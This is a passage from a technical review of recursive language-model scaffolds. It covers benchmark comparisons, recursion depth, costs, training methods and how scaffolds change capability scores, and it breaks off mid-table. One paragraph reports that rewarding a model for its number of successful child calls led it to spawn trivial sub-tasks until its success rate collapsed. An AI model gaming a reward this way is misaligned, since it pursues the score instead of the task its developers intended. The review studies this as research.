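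Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason RLMs work. Their evidence comes from their own method, SRLM, which runs eight attempts in parallel and picks one based on agreement between the attempts, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5 on OOLONG, SRLM scored 60.7 without child calls, while a single RLM run with child calls scored 53.0. The running times were roughly equal, but eight attempts use about eight times as many tokens as one. Adding child calls raised SRLM's OOLONG score to 65.5, so each technique seems to add to the other's gains.

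Prime Intellect, which builds on the RLM and so has an interest in its success, got mixed results with GPT-5-mini on three versions of OOLONG. When the text already contained the labels, the RLM counted them with ordinary code, made no child calls and got perfect scores. When the model had to work out the labels itself, the RLM did worse than the plain model, and advice to rely on child calls lowered its score further. This suggests that child calls don't reliably help with labelling, though GPT-5-mini may simply be worse than GPT-5 at running the process. On the harder Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, the RLM did far better than the plain model.

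### Other scaffolds on the same tasks

Whether a scaffold uses child calls is a poor guide to how it ranks. The best and worst of the three scaffolds compared in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) both used them. The comparison used GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. In earlier measurements cited in the paper, plain GPT-5 scored 59.2, an RLM 64.4, and the coding agent Codex, which used text-matching rules in a single context, 71.8. The paper's own scaffold scored 81.4. In it, the parent writes a script that starts many children, each a full agent with its own files and tools.

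Lumer and colleagues attribute their gain over Codex to the scaffold, because both used the same model. They also used an extra GPT-5 call to format each answer as required, which may have helped a little.

The model doesn't necessarily have to write the loop itself. *LCM*, a paper from the company Voltropy, describes a coding agent whose scaffold splits the input and runs the child calls in parallel. With Opus 4.6, the agent beat Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens. However, Voltropy was testing its own product. The agent also compacts its history in a new way, so the child calls may account for only part of its lead.

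Compaction can do better than it did in the main experiment, where it trailed the RLM by 21 points with GPT-5. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested several methods on BrowseComp-Plus, using Qwen3.6-27B with a 32,000-token context limit. Codex-style summarisation scored about 53%, the best of the existing methods, which included an RLM. Compaction may have done worse in the main experiment partly because its summariser was weak, though the model and set-up also differed.

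### Where the plain model wins

An RLM performs better relative to the plain model as the input gets longer. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs at lengths from about 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The plain model's scores fell as the input grew, most quickly on OOLONG-Pairs, where the work required grows fastest with length. The RLM's scores fell more slowly, and it beat plain GPT-5 at every length above about 16,000 tokens.

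Other studies found a much higher crossover point. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the RLM on about 650 OOLONG questions and 500 from LongBench-v2, the benchmark that includes CodeQA. It often did worse than the plain model on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens. Wang found the same on OOLONG inputs of up to 65,536 tokens, where Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone and 60.0% as an RLM. Some of the lost points were due to formatting errors, such as returning the code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

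In Wang's tests, running models as RLMs lowered their scores even on S-NIAH, the easiest of the tasks, which asks a model to find one sentence in a long text. DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 both scored 100% alone, but 85% and 90% as RLMs. DeepSeek also took 89 seconds per question as an RLM, up from 4. The samples were small, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a model that can already find the sentence has little to gain from writing a program to look for it.

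Scores still fall on very long inputs when a model can make child calls. In Lumer and colleagues' scaffold, GPT-5 scored above 90% at every length up to 16,000 tokens, but 67% at 4 million. Each length had about 15 questions, so the scores are very noisy.

### Two Qwen models in November 2026

In their November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared an older and a newer Qwen model on eight long-context benchmarks. The table gives the average scores before any training to work as an RLM:

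| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Pi (coding agent) | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| REPL without child calls | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| RLM | 15.3 | 46.1 |

The same scaffold lowered the weaker model's average by 7 points and raised the stronger model's by almost 16. Nearly all of the weaker model's drop appeared with the REPL alone, and adding child calls made little further difference. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier observation that models without enough coding ability struggle as RLMs.

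For the stronger model, the REPL added 6 points and the full RLM added another 9.6. Those 9.6 points include the benefit of both child calls and the RLM's limit on how much printed output the root sees, which the REPL version lacked. The results therefore don't show that child calls contributed more than offloading.

The gain also depends heavily on one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, which this time used the full collection of about 456 million tokens. The plain model again scored zero on it, while the REPL version scored 34.7 and the RLM 64.8. Without this benchmark, the plain model averages 34.8, the REPL version 36.8 and the RLM 43.4, so the RLM's gain over the plain model falls from almost 16 points to under 9.

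The 30-point difference on BrowseComp-Plus is surprising, because child calls added only 3 points for GPT-5. The collection is roughly 50 times larger here, so a keyword search probably returns far more text than the root can read, and children could read it instead. But a root with no limit on printed output could also fill its own window with search results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

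Qwen3.8-27B made at least one child call in only 43% of its RLM runs. In the other 57%, any gain must have come from the rest of the scaffold. Both Qwen models are much smaller than today's frontier models. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra as an RLM, but only as a reference for their training experiments, so these results don't show what the scaffold adds to a model of that strength.

### Why the average run costs more than the typical one

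In the main experiment, the median RLM run cost less than the median run of the plain model, but the mean RLM run cost more because a few runs were very expensive. On OOLONG, RLM runs with child calls cost $0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Plain GPT-5 cost $0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.02, because each run reads an input of the same length once and then answers.

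For example, if 45 of the 50 runs cost $0.15 and the other five cost $2.95, the mean would be $0.43 and the standard deviation about $0.84. These are close to the real figures, even though nine runs out of ten would cost about as much as the plain model. Zhang and colleagues found that the expensive runs tend to be those where the model struggles to find an answer. It may check a result repeatedly or start over with a new round of child calls.

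A typical run can be cheap because the root doesn't have to read everything and the children used a cheaper model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, if they fitted in its window. The RLM averaged $0.99. Without child calls, it averaged $0.44 and scored almost the same. On OOLONG-Pairs, child calls instead cut the mean cost from $0.69 to $0.33 and raised the score.

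### Inputs that don't divide neatly

Most of these tasks have long inputs that a program can cut into pieces or search. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the other parts of LongBench-v2 and found that RLMs helped more with code and structured data than with long documents and conversation histories. In Zhang and colleagues' November experiments, Qwen3.8-27B scored lower as an RLM (53.1) than alone (58.2) on ExpertLongBench. That benchmark had the shortest inputs of the eight, at about 31,000 tokens.

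A piece of text can also look irrelevant until the model has read another piece. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified body tied to a ship's wheel. In the ship's log, the captain writes that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A child that reads only one of these passages can't tell that the captain died.

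Their scaffold has the model summarise each document, then reread each one alongside the summaries of all the others. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it beat the best of nine other systems, which included an RLM and Claude Code, by 20 points on one benchmark of large document collections and by 8 on another. All nine failed to account for the deaths on the ship. In principle, the root of an RLM could write the same two-round program, so the RLM's weaker results may come from models that haven't been trained to use it well, rather than from a limit of the RLM scaffold itself.

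The main experiment also has no tasks that require the model to act, such as fixing software or breaking into a computer system, although many capability evaluations consist of such tasks. *Context Language Models* did include an RLM in a test on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where ordinary summarising was again the strongest of the existing methods.

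## Does deeper recursion help?

In most RLM experiments so far, the children were plain model calls that couldn't delegate further. At recursion depth 2 or more, a child can have its own REPL and start its own children, so the number of model instances can grow quickly. If every instance that can delegate starts ten children, a run has 11 instances at depth 1, 111 at depth 2 and 1,111 at depth 3. With *b* children each and depth *d*, the total is (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1).

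The number of model calls is higher still, because an instance with a REPL calls the model once per round. If each of these instances takes five rounds, the totals are 15, 155 and 1,555 calls.

A run can cut its input into many small pieces without deep recursion. A loop in the root's code can start 1,000 children directly, which takes 1,001 instances instead of the 1,111 in a deeper tree and gives each child at the bottom the same amount of text. A second level is more useful when the child has to work out how to do its part. Suppose the safety inspectorate has 30 long reports, each with its own layout and cause codes. At depth 1, the root has to inspect all 30 layouts and write code for each, and everything it prints stays in its history. At depth 2, it can give each report to a child that inspects the layout, splits the report into 40 pieces and corrects its own mistakes. This adds only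 30 instances to the 1,200 plain calls the root would have needed anyway.

### Limits on the tree

Sub-agents in Claude Code have been able to start their own sub-agents since June 2026. Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) gives a limit of five levels, "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". A new version in July turned nesting off by default and made the depth adjustable, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). Anthropic's current documentation gives a default of three levels. The default maximum depth is therefore five, one or three, depending on the version.

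The same depth can also mean different things in different scaffolds. Two levels of sub-agents in Claude Code and depth 2 in an RLM both allow two levels below the root, but the bottom level is made up of agents with tools in Claude Code and plain model calls in an RLM. Sub-agents at Claude Code's depth limit normally don't have the delegation tool, so they have to do the work themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, `rlm_query` still works at the limit, but it starts a plain model call.

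A depth limit does little to control costs, because even a run at depth 1 can have thousands of children. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of sub-agents in a session, but by default only 20 can run at once. Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) reports that a spending limit set with `--max-budget-usd` now stops sub-agents too. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has default limits of five levels, five active children per agent and eight sub-agents running at once.

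These limits can interfere with each other. A sub-agent in Claude Code usually waits for its own children to report back. If waiting sub-agents count as running, a root that starts 20 of them uses up every slot, and none of the 20 can start a child. The error message also includes an instruction not to retry. A run that is allowed a depth of three could then reach a depth of only one.

### GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder at depths 1 to 3

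Zhang and colleagues ran both of their main models at depths up to 3. The table shows the scores in percent:

| Model and task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
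| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 gained 18 points on OOLONG-Pairs between depth 1 and depth 3, but the test has only 20 questions. If its scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error on that gain is about 22 points. The score rose at each depth, which is encouraging, but three equally good settings would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The peak on CodeQA at depth 2 is probably chance, since the three scores were 31, 33 and 29 correct answers out of 50.

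Depth made a bigger difference for Qwen3-Coder, raising its score on one benchmark and lowering it on another. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model answered 67 of 150 questions correctly at depth 1 and 102 at depth 2, a gain far too large to be chance. On OOLONG, its score was 22 points lower at depth 2 than at depth 1, with a margin of error of about 18 points, and still 16 points lower at depth 3.

The costs suggest that GPT-5 rarely built large trees. Its mean cost per question on OOLONG-Pairs was $0.33 at depths 1 and 2 and $0.39 at depth 3. On BrowseComp-Plus, the mean cost fell from $0.99 at depth 1 to $0.55 at depth 2 and $0.51 at depth 3. If the number of calls had grown tenfold with each level, these costs would have risen sharply.

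Cost rose sharply only on OOLONG at depth 2, where the mean was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. One run at about $24 and 49 at $0.64 would produce those figures. The mean fell back to $0.51 at depth 3, so a few runaway runs probably caused the increase at depth 2.

### Do syntax errors explain Qwen3-Coder's results?

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's lower average at greater depth to syntax errors (code that Python can't run). It made many more of these than GPT-5 did. A plain child writes no code, so only the root can make such errors at depth 1, but at depth 2 the children can make them too.

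This could explain the fall on OOLONG, but not the 23-point rise on BrowseComp-Plus, where the children also had to write code. That rise nearly offsets the losses elsewhere, so the average over the four tasks drops only from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.8 at depth 2.

The two results are compatible if failed children do more damage on OOLONG than on BrowseComp-Plus. Suppose the root starts ten children and each has an independent 10% chance of returning nothing useful. OOLONG needs the labels from all ten, and all ten succeed only 35% of the time. On BrowseComp-Plus, the answer may depend on documents held by just two of the children, and both succeed 81% of the time. A child with a REPL can also search a large batch of documents with code, which a plain child can't do. On BrowseComp-Plus, the benefit of searching may have outweighed the errors.

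The published error counts can't confirm this because they come only from runs at depth 1. They also include errors from many runs that ended with a correct answer, since the REPL reports the error and the model can try again. To test the explanation, researchers would have to count the errors in the children's sessions and check whether the children recovered from them.

The longer prompt for deeper recursion may also have contributed. Qwen3-Coder already had conflicting advice about child calls, and the longer prompt adds to it by describing `rlm_query` as slower and more expensive but more powerful. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini presumably ran the child sessions, so having a stronger model at every level can't fully explain GPT-5's better results with deeper recursion.

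### Wang's reproduction

Wang tested depth 2 with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and concluded that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". The scores are again in percent:

| Model and task | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0† | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

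† The model found the answers but gave them in the wrong format.

Each score comes from a single run over 20 questions. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek answered 17 correctly at depth 1 and 14 at depth 2. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals, 64% to 95% and 48% to 85%, overlap widely. If the extra level made no difference, a gap of three or more questions would still appear about 45% of the time. Kimi K2's five-point drop on OOLONG amounts to one question.

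Wang acknowledges the lack of repeated runs but argues that the effects are large enough to trust, citing DeepSeek's fall from 100% to 70% on S-NIAH. A fall that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. However, this fall is between the plain model and depth 2, and half of it had already happened at depth 1. The result is better evidence against using an RLM on easy retrieval tasks than against adding a second level of recursion.

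Wang also concludes that one level of recursion helps on complex tasks, but the only evidence is DeepSeek's higher score on OOLONG, which is at least partly due to formatting. In the other three rows, the plain model beat the RLM at both depths.

A single child could have read any of the OOLONG inputs whole, so a second level of recursion had little to do on these tasks. Wang's results therefore don't show how deeper recursion performs on inputs of several million tokens.

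The increase in running time is more convincing. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds as a plain model, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. The second level made it almost four times slower, yet token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100 per question. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early or got stuck in loops that took a long time but produced little text. Slow responses from the provider could also have contributed, or the count may have missed some tokens from the nested sessions.

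One of the failed runs may have a simpler explanation than overthinking. The task was to find a "magic number" hidden in a text, and DeepSeek at depth 2 answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang takes this as a sign that deep recursion made the model lose track of its input. But a child call that received the question without the text would probably give the same answer. The printed question also asks for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a blank that the test script failed to fill in. A model that reads the whole text can still find the hidden number even with the question worded this way.

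### Four tasks in a row

Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 paper tests recursion more directly, using chains of four tasks. The model starts with only the first task and submits its answer through a function called `unlock`. If the answer is correct, the function returns the next task and its data. The model gets at most two attempts at each task. The researchers built 2,000 chains from 87 long-context tasks and set no limit on recursion depth.

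They tested Qwen3.8-27B and RLM-27B, a version of it trained to work as an RLM. Left to themselves, both models worked through the whole chain in one root history. In a second set-up, a hint told them to solve one task and then hand the remaining ones to a fresh RLM. In a third, the models had extra training on examples of this strategy. The table shows the percentage of chains in which the model solved all four tasks, with margins of error of about two points:

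| Model | No hint | Hint to recurse | Trained to recurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| RLM-27B | 55.2 | 47.2 | 77.5 |

Programmers call this strategy tail recursion because each session's last step is to hand the remaining tasks to a new one. Each session starts at most one other, so a chain of four tasks needs only four sessions, even though it reaches depth 3.

The hint lowered RLM-27B's score by 8 points, but training on the same strategy raised it by 22. An evaluator who tried only the hint would have concluded that recursion hurts this model. However, the extra training roughly halved Qwen3.8-27B's score. That model was much less reliable on the individual tasks, and passing the rest of the chain to a fresh copy doesn't help a model that gets stuck on the task it kept.

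RLM-27B's partial scores support the idea that the growing history caused errors. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every task, solving 55.2% of chains would have meant solving about 70% of the individual tasks. It solved 74.5%, so its failures tended to come late in the chain, when the history was longest. After the recursion training, it solved 84.4% of the individual tasks, close to the 85% expected from an even spread of failures.

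RLM-27B may do worse than expected on the chains partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks. They picked ones that RLM-27B solved and Qwen3.8-27B didn't reliably solve, based on three attempts each. A model usually does somewhat worse on new attempts at tasks chosen because it had done well on them, so the 90% expected from RLM-27B's success rate on single tasks is probably too high. This doesn't affect the comparison between 55.2% and 77.5%, since both come from the same kind of chain.

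The experiment also doesn't show whether the sessions have to be nested. A root could start a fresh RLM for the first task, collect the answer, unlock the second task and start another fresh RLM for it. Every task would get a clean history, but no session would be more than one level below the root. If a model trained to do this also solved about 77% of the chains, the benefit would come from the fresh contexts, not the depth. The comparison also needs a model given the same amount of extra training on solving chains in a single history, because some of the gain may come from practice with chains.

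### Depth is a permission

A depth setting limits how many levels a model can delegate, but the model may not use them all. Qwen3.8-27B made no child calls at all in 57% of its RLM runs in the November experiments. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder runs at depths 2 and 3 went beyond the first level. GPT-5's score of 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs may come from deeper trees, the longer prompt, or chance.

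If few runs use the extra level, its effect on the average score will be small. Suppose a second level raises the score by 20 points in the runs that use it, and 20% of runs do. The average then rises by 4 points. On a 50-question test that is two questions, a difference the experiment would almost certainly fail to detect.

A fair test of the second level would keep the prompt the same and change only the recursion limit. Comparing the runs that used the second level with those that didn't would be misleading, because a model may start nested sessions mainly on questions it finds hard. In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, an evaluator could use the depth-2 prompt in both conditions and set the limit to 1 in one of them, so that every `rlm_query` there starts a plain child. Only the children's abilities would then differ between the conditions.

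The evaluator should also record how many sessions ran at each level and what share of runs used the second level. If only 3% of runs used the second level, it can't have changed the average score by more than 3 points, so a larger difference must have another cause.

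## Can a model be trained to delegate to itself?

Most of the models in the experiments so far learned how to use the scaffold from a prompt. If such a model scores low, the sub-tasks may be too hard for it, or it may be able to solve them but not know how to split up the work, call its children and return the result. Training the model on the scaffold can help distinguish these explanations. It can also reverse a conclusion, as it did for RLM-27B on the chained tasks.

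### Copying a larger model

The simplest method is imitation. To make RLM-Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder, a model 60 times as large, as an RLM on 750 long-document tasks and collected 2,250 runs. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one round, which left 1,072. Each round became a training example, with the root's history as the input and the larger model's next message as the target. A script corrected common mistakes, such as mixing up the two ways of marking a final answer.

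The training data contained only the root's messages, because Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the small model can already handle a child call, which is an ordinary request, and that the hard part is working in the REPL and knowing when to delegate. Training took the equivalent of two days on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Compared with untrained Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold, scores on the four test tasks rose by a median of 28.3% in relative terms, and runs were more than three times as fast.

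The training tasks were unrelated to the test tasks, so the model probably learned something general about using the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that correcting mistakes in the training data made the final model much better, which suggests that part of the gain came from something as basic as submitting answers properly. If so, the untrained model lost some points because it didn't know the scaffold's conventions.

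### Short practice and long tests

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a better model to copy. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In their November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on longer ones. The table shows the scores on the long versions before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

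| Task (test length relative to training) | Plain model | REPL without child calls | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (64×) | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks (2–8×) | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro (8×) | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG (8×) | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (4×) | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
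| Ada-LEval (16×) | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

MRCRv2 has the most impressive ratio but provides little evidence about self-calls. The model has to find and reproduce particular passages in a long text. It was trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two such passages and tested on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens with eight. A search program written for the short text also works on the long one, and the REPL version improved a great deal without any child calls. The comparison with the plain model was also unfair, because the texts were far longer than its context window.

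OOLONG is better evidence for self-calls, since ordinary code can't classify the questions. The RLM's score almost doubled on it, while the REPL version's fell to zero. The plain model often did better than the RLM on the short practice tasks, but little of that advantage carried over to the long ones. The later scores may be somewhat too high, because each test had only 20 to 115 questions and Zhang and colleagues report the best saved version from each training run.

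Further experiments tested whether a strategy carries over to a new subject. One model was trained to sort questions by type and then tested on identifying spam in a text four times as long. Another was trained to find texts with a similar writing style and then tested on finding related mathematics problems. The RLM's gains carried over better than those of the other set-ups. In each pair of tasks, the root can use nearly the same program for both, because the children make the judgements that depend on the subject. However, the writing and mathematics prompts included the same extra hint, which may have made the shared strategy easier to reuse.

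### Why seeing less can help a model learn

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, from September 2026, offers a possible explanation. It compares two models trained on the same worked computations to predict the same next tokens. The whole-trace model reads everything written so far, as in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while the recursive model reads only the context of the current sub-problem. Despite its title, the paper doesn't use a REPL.

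The theory assumes that a learner picks the simplest rule that fits its training data. If the true rule takes *k* bits to describe and the learner sees *n* independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

A whole-trace model can imitate the recursive rule, and the description gets longer only by about a constant factor. Recursion should therefore give little advantage on data like the training data.

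On other data, the whole-trace model can go wrong by learning a shortcut. Suppose a number from an earlier step happens to equal the final answer in every training example. Copying that number is then simpler than doing the calculation, and it fits the data perfectly. The recursive model can't learn this rule because it can't see the number. If it solves a sub-problem correctly in training, it will solve it correctly inside any larger problem, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will solve new sub-problems.

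In the experiments, small six-layer models evaluated expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit (here 7). The training computations were at most 595 tokens long:

| Length of test computation | Recursive model (%) | Whole-trace model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 595 tokens | 99.6 or higher | 99.6 or higher |
| 1 to 1.25 times the limit | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
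| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The whole-trace model falls to about chance. The recursive model declines only on the longest computations, where some individual contexts are longer than any in training.

To check that shortcuts were to blame, the researchers planted some in the training problems. In one test, a number deep in the computation always matched the answer during training, and both models scored 100%. When the researchers broke this link, the recursive model scored 87.3%, while the whole-trace model scored 7.0% and gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. With five other planted shortcuts, the recursive model scored at least 86% and the whole-trace model at most 15%.

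These models didn't have to work out how to split a problem, because the training data marked where every call began and ended. Also, hiding context helps only when the hidden text is irrelevant, and in the *Dracula* example it was relevant.

### Rewarding the children

When training rewards only the final answer, a child that does its job well in a failed run gets no credit for it. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, therefore give every call in the tree its own reward:

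*R* = *s* + λ × (average success of its direct children)

Here *s* is the call's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for good delegation. With λ = 0.4, a call that succeeds while one of its two children fails gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Training compares each reward with the average root reward from other attempts at the same task. Each level of the tree gets equal weight, so the root's influence doesn't shrink as the number of children grows.

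The bonus depends on the children's average success because a model can exploit a bonus based on their number. If every successful child earned its parent 0.4, succeeding with three children given trivial sub-tasks would earn it more than solving the task. When Gandhi and colleagues tried such a bonus, the model launched more and more children on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. In the main experiments, they used a bonus on only one of three tasks, OOLONG's Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, because the untrained model already delegated enough on the other two.

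The clearest gain came on TextCraft-Synth, a game in which an agent crafts items from ingredients that it may have to craft first. The models were trained on medium tasks. On hard ones, the recursive agent solved 88%, while a single agent with similar training solved 20%, even though its context window was large enough. On the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, the recursive agent averaged 0.32 and the single agent 0.20. On a set of 50 web research questions, the recursive agent succeeded on 40% and the single agent on 24%, but with so few questions that gap could be chance.

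Recursion depth and speed both depended on the task. In the crafting game, agents trained with a limit of six levels went as deep as ten when allowed to. On the transcripts, nearly all successful runs used one level of children. Running children in parallel made the recursive agent 2.5 times faster on hard crafting tasks, but it was 14 times slower on the transcripts and 18 times slower on the web questions.

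### When training teaches less delegation

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, which may not be delegation. After training on the six short tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested their models on the eight harder benchmarks from the November experiments. Qwen3-30B-A3B's average as an RLM rose from 15.3 to 22.3, but the share of its runs with at least one child call fell from 49.5% to 35.8% as it learned to rely more on ordinary code. It also hit the 40-round limit half as often, so part of the gain probably came from finishing on time. The trained RLM still scored no better than the untrained plain model, which averaged 22.6.

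The stronger Qwen3.8-27B learned to make more child calls per run, but its average score rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. Large gains on longer versions of the practice tasks therefore carried over only weakly to different tasks. Gains also failed to carry over when a model was trained only on GraphWalks, which involves following links in a graph. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 on the long version of that task but stayed at 0.32 on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training taught task-specific behaviour as well as how to use the scaffold.

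### Practice with faked children

Zhang and colleagues trained RLM-27B with a more targeted method, which they call surrogate harness training. For each of the eight benchmarks, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 a separate set of example tasks and some of the untrained model's runs. Opus worked out a program that an RLM could use to solve the benchmark. It then built a practice environment with different content that the same program would solve.

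For BrowseComp-Plus, the practice environment was an invented encyclopedia with 1,000 towns, about 5,900 people and 7,000 works, paired with 2,000 questions that required following links between articles. When the root sent an article to a child, a function simulated the child by looking up the right answer instead of calling a model. To keep this realistic, the function limited the length of requests and made mistakes 3 to 13% of the time. Three of the eight environments used simulated children, which greatly reduces the compute needed for practice because only the root model has to run.

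Zhang and colleagues then had an RLM solve the practice tasks with the program as a hint, and kept the runs that passed an automatic check and a review by GPT-5-mini. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 8,015 root runs and 1,465 child runs, so that it would use these strategies by itself. They also tried reinforcement learning in the same environments without hints:

| | Untrained | Reinforcement learning, short tasks | Reinforcement learning, practice environments | RLM-27B |
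|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 46.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 | 58.5 |
| Runs with a child call (%) | 43.2 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 97.4 |
| Rounds per run | 18.4 | 16.9 | 16.1 | 6.5 |
| Runs that reached the round limit (%) | 32.9 | 25.4 | 19.0 | 1.1 |

RLM-27B delegates in nearly every run because it was trained to imitate runs that did. Reinforcement learning in the same environments raised the score but hardly changed how often the model delegated. RLM-27B's score rose from 51.4 to 82.0 on LooGLE v2, a set of questions about very long texts, but only from 64.8 to 64.9 on BrowseComp-Plus, though it used far fewer rounds there.

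The main limitation is that every benchmark in the test had a practice environment built for it, so RLM-27B already knew how to solve the questions even though the questions themselves were new. Its score of 58.5 shows that a model can learn a given strategy from invented material and apply it to real tasks, but not that it can find a good strategy for an unfamiliar task. The LongCoT-mini hints raise the same problem.

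The two reinforcement learning runs used the same method, so comparing them shows roughly how much the targeting matters. Training on the practice environments led to an average score 4.4 points higher than training on the short tasks. To test for a more general skill, researchers could train on seven of the environments and test on the benchmark for the eighth, then repeat this for each of the eight.

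### What the gap before and after training shows

Gandhi and colleagues compared trained agents with each other. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, also report how the same small model, Qwen3-4B, did before training. They used the crafting game and TextWorld-Sync, a text game that requires coordination. The table shows success rates in percent:

| Set-up | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
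|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 23.1 | 13.0 |
| With delegation, untrained | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| Single agent, trained | 33.1 | 38.9 |
| With delegation, trained by Gandhi and colleagues' method | 68.9 | 51.9 |

Before training, being able to delegate added only three or four points. An evaluator who tested the model only at that stage would have concluded that self-calls barely help it. After training, the agent that could delegate beat the single agent by 36 points on the crafting game and 13 on the text game. Lyu and colleagues raised the scores further, to 74.3 and 65.1, by training the model to write success criteria for each child before it starts and to score its work against them.

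But hidden skill at delegating explains at most part of the gap. The single agent also improved with training, by 10 points on the crafting game and 26 on the text game, so the models were learning the games too. Each agent could take only 20 steps, while single agents in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments needed about 250 for the hard crafting tasks they solved. If the single agent here had the same limit, some of the advantage of delegation came from the extra steps it allowed.

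A large gap shows that the untrained score was a poor guide to what the model could do after training. Whether the model already had the ability depends on what the training supplied. The evidence that it did is fairly strong for RLM-Qwen3-8B, which improved on unrelated tasks after brief training. It is weaker for Qwen3-4B, which practised the same games it was tested on for hundreds of training updates, and for RLM-27B, which was shown a strategy for each benchmark. A small gap doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since Qwen3.8-27B gained 2.4 points from one kind of training and 12.4 from another.

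## Whose capability does such a score measure?

Training changes a model's weights, so it arguably produces a different model. A scaffold can change the score just as much without changing the weights. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a verified score of 30.2% for Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Twelve days later, Prime Intellect reported 95.5% for the same model in Prime Agent, its coding agent built around recursive self-calls.

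One interpretation is that both scores measure the whole system, and that models can be compared fairly only when they share a scaffold. Another is that Opus 5 could play the games all along and poor management hid that ability. The difference may not matter to someone judging how dangerous a model is, because they need to know the best result a capable user could get.

These views mostly answer different questions. Let *s*(*m*, *h*) be the average score that model *m* would get in scaffold *h* over many runs:

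| Question | What to look at |
|---|---|
| Which model is better? | *s*(*m*₁, *h*) and *s*(*m*₂, *h*), with the same *h* |
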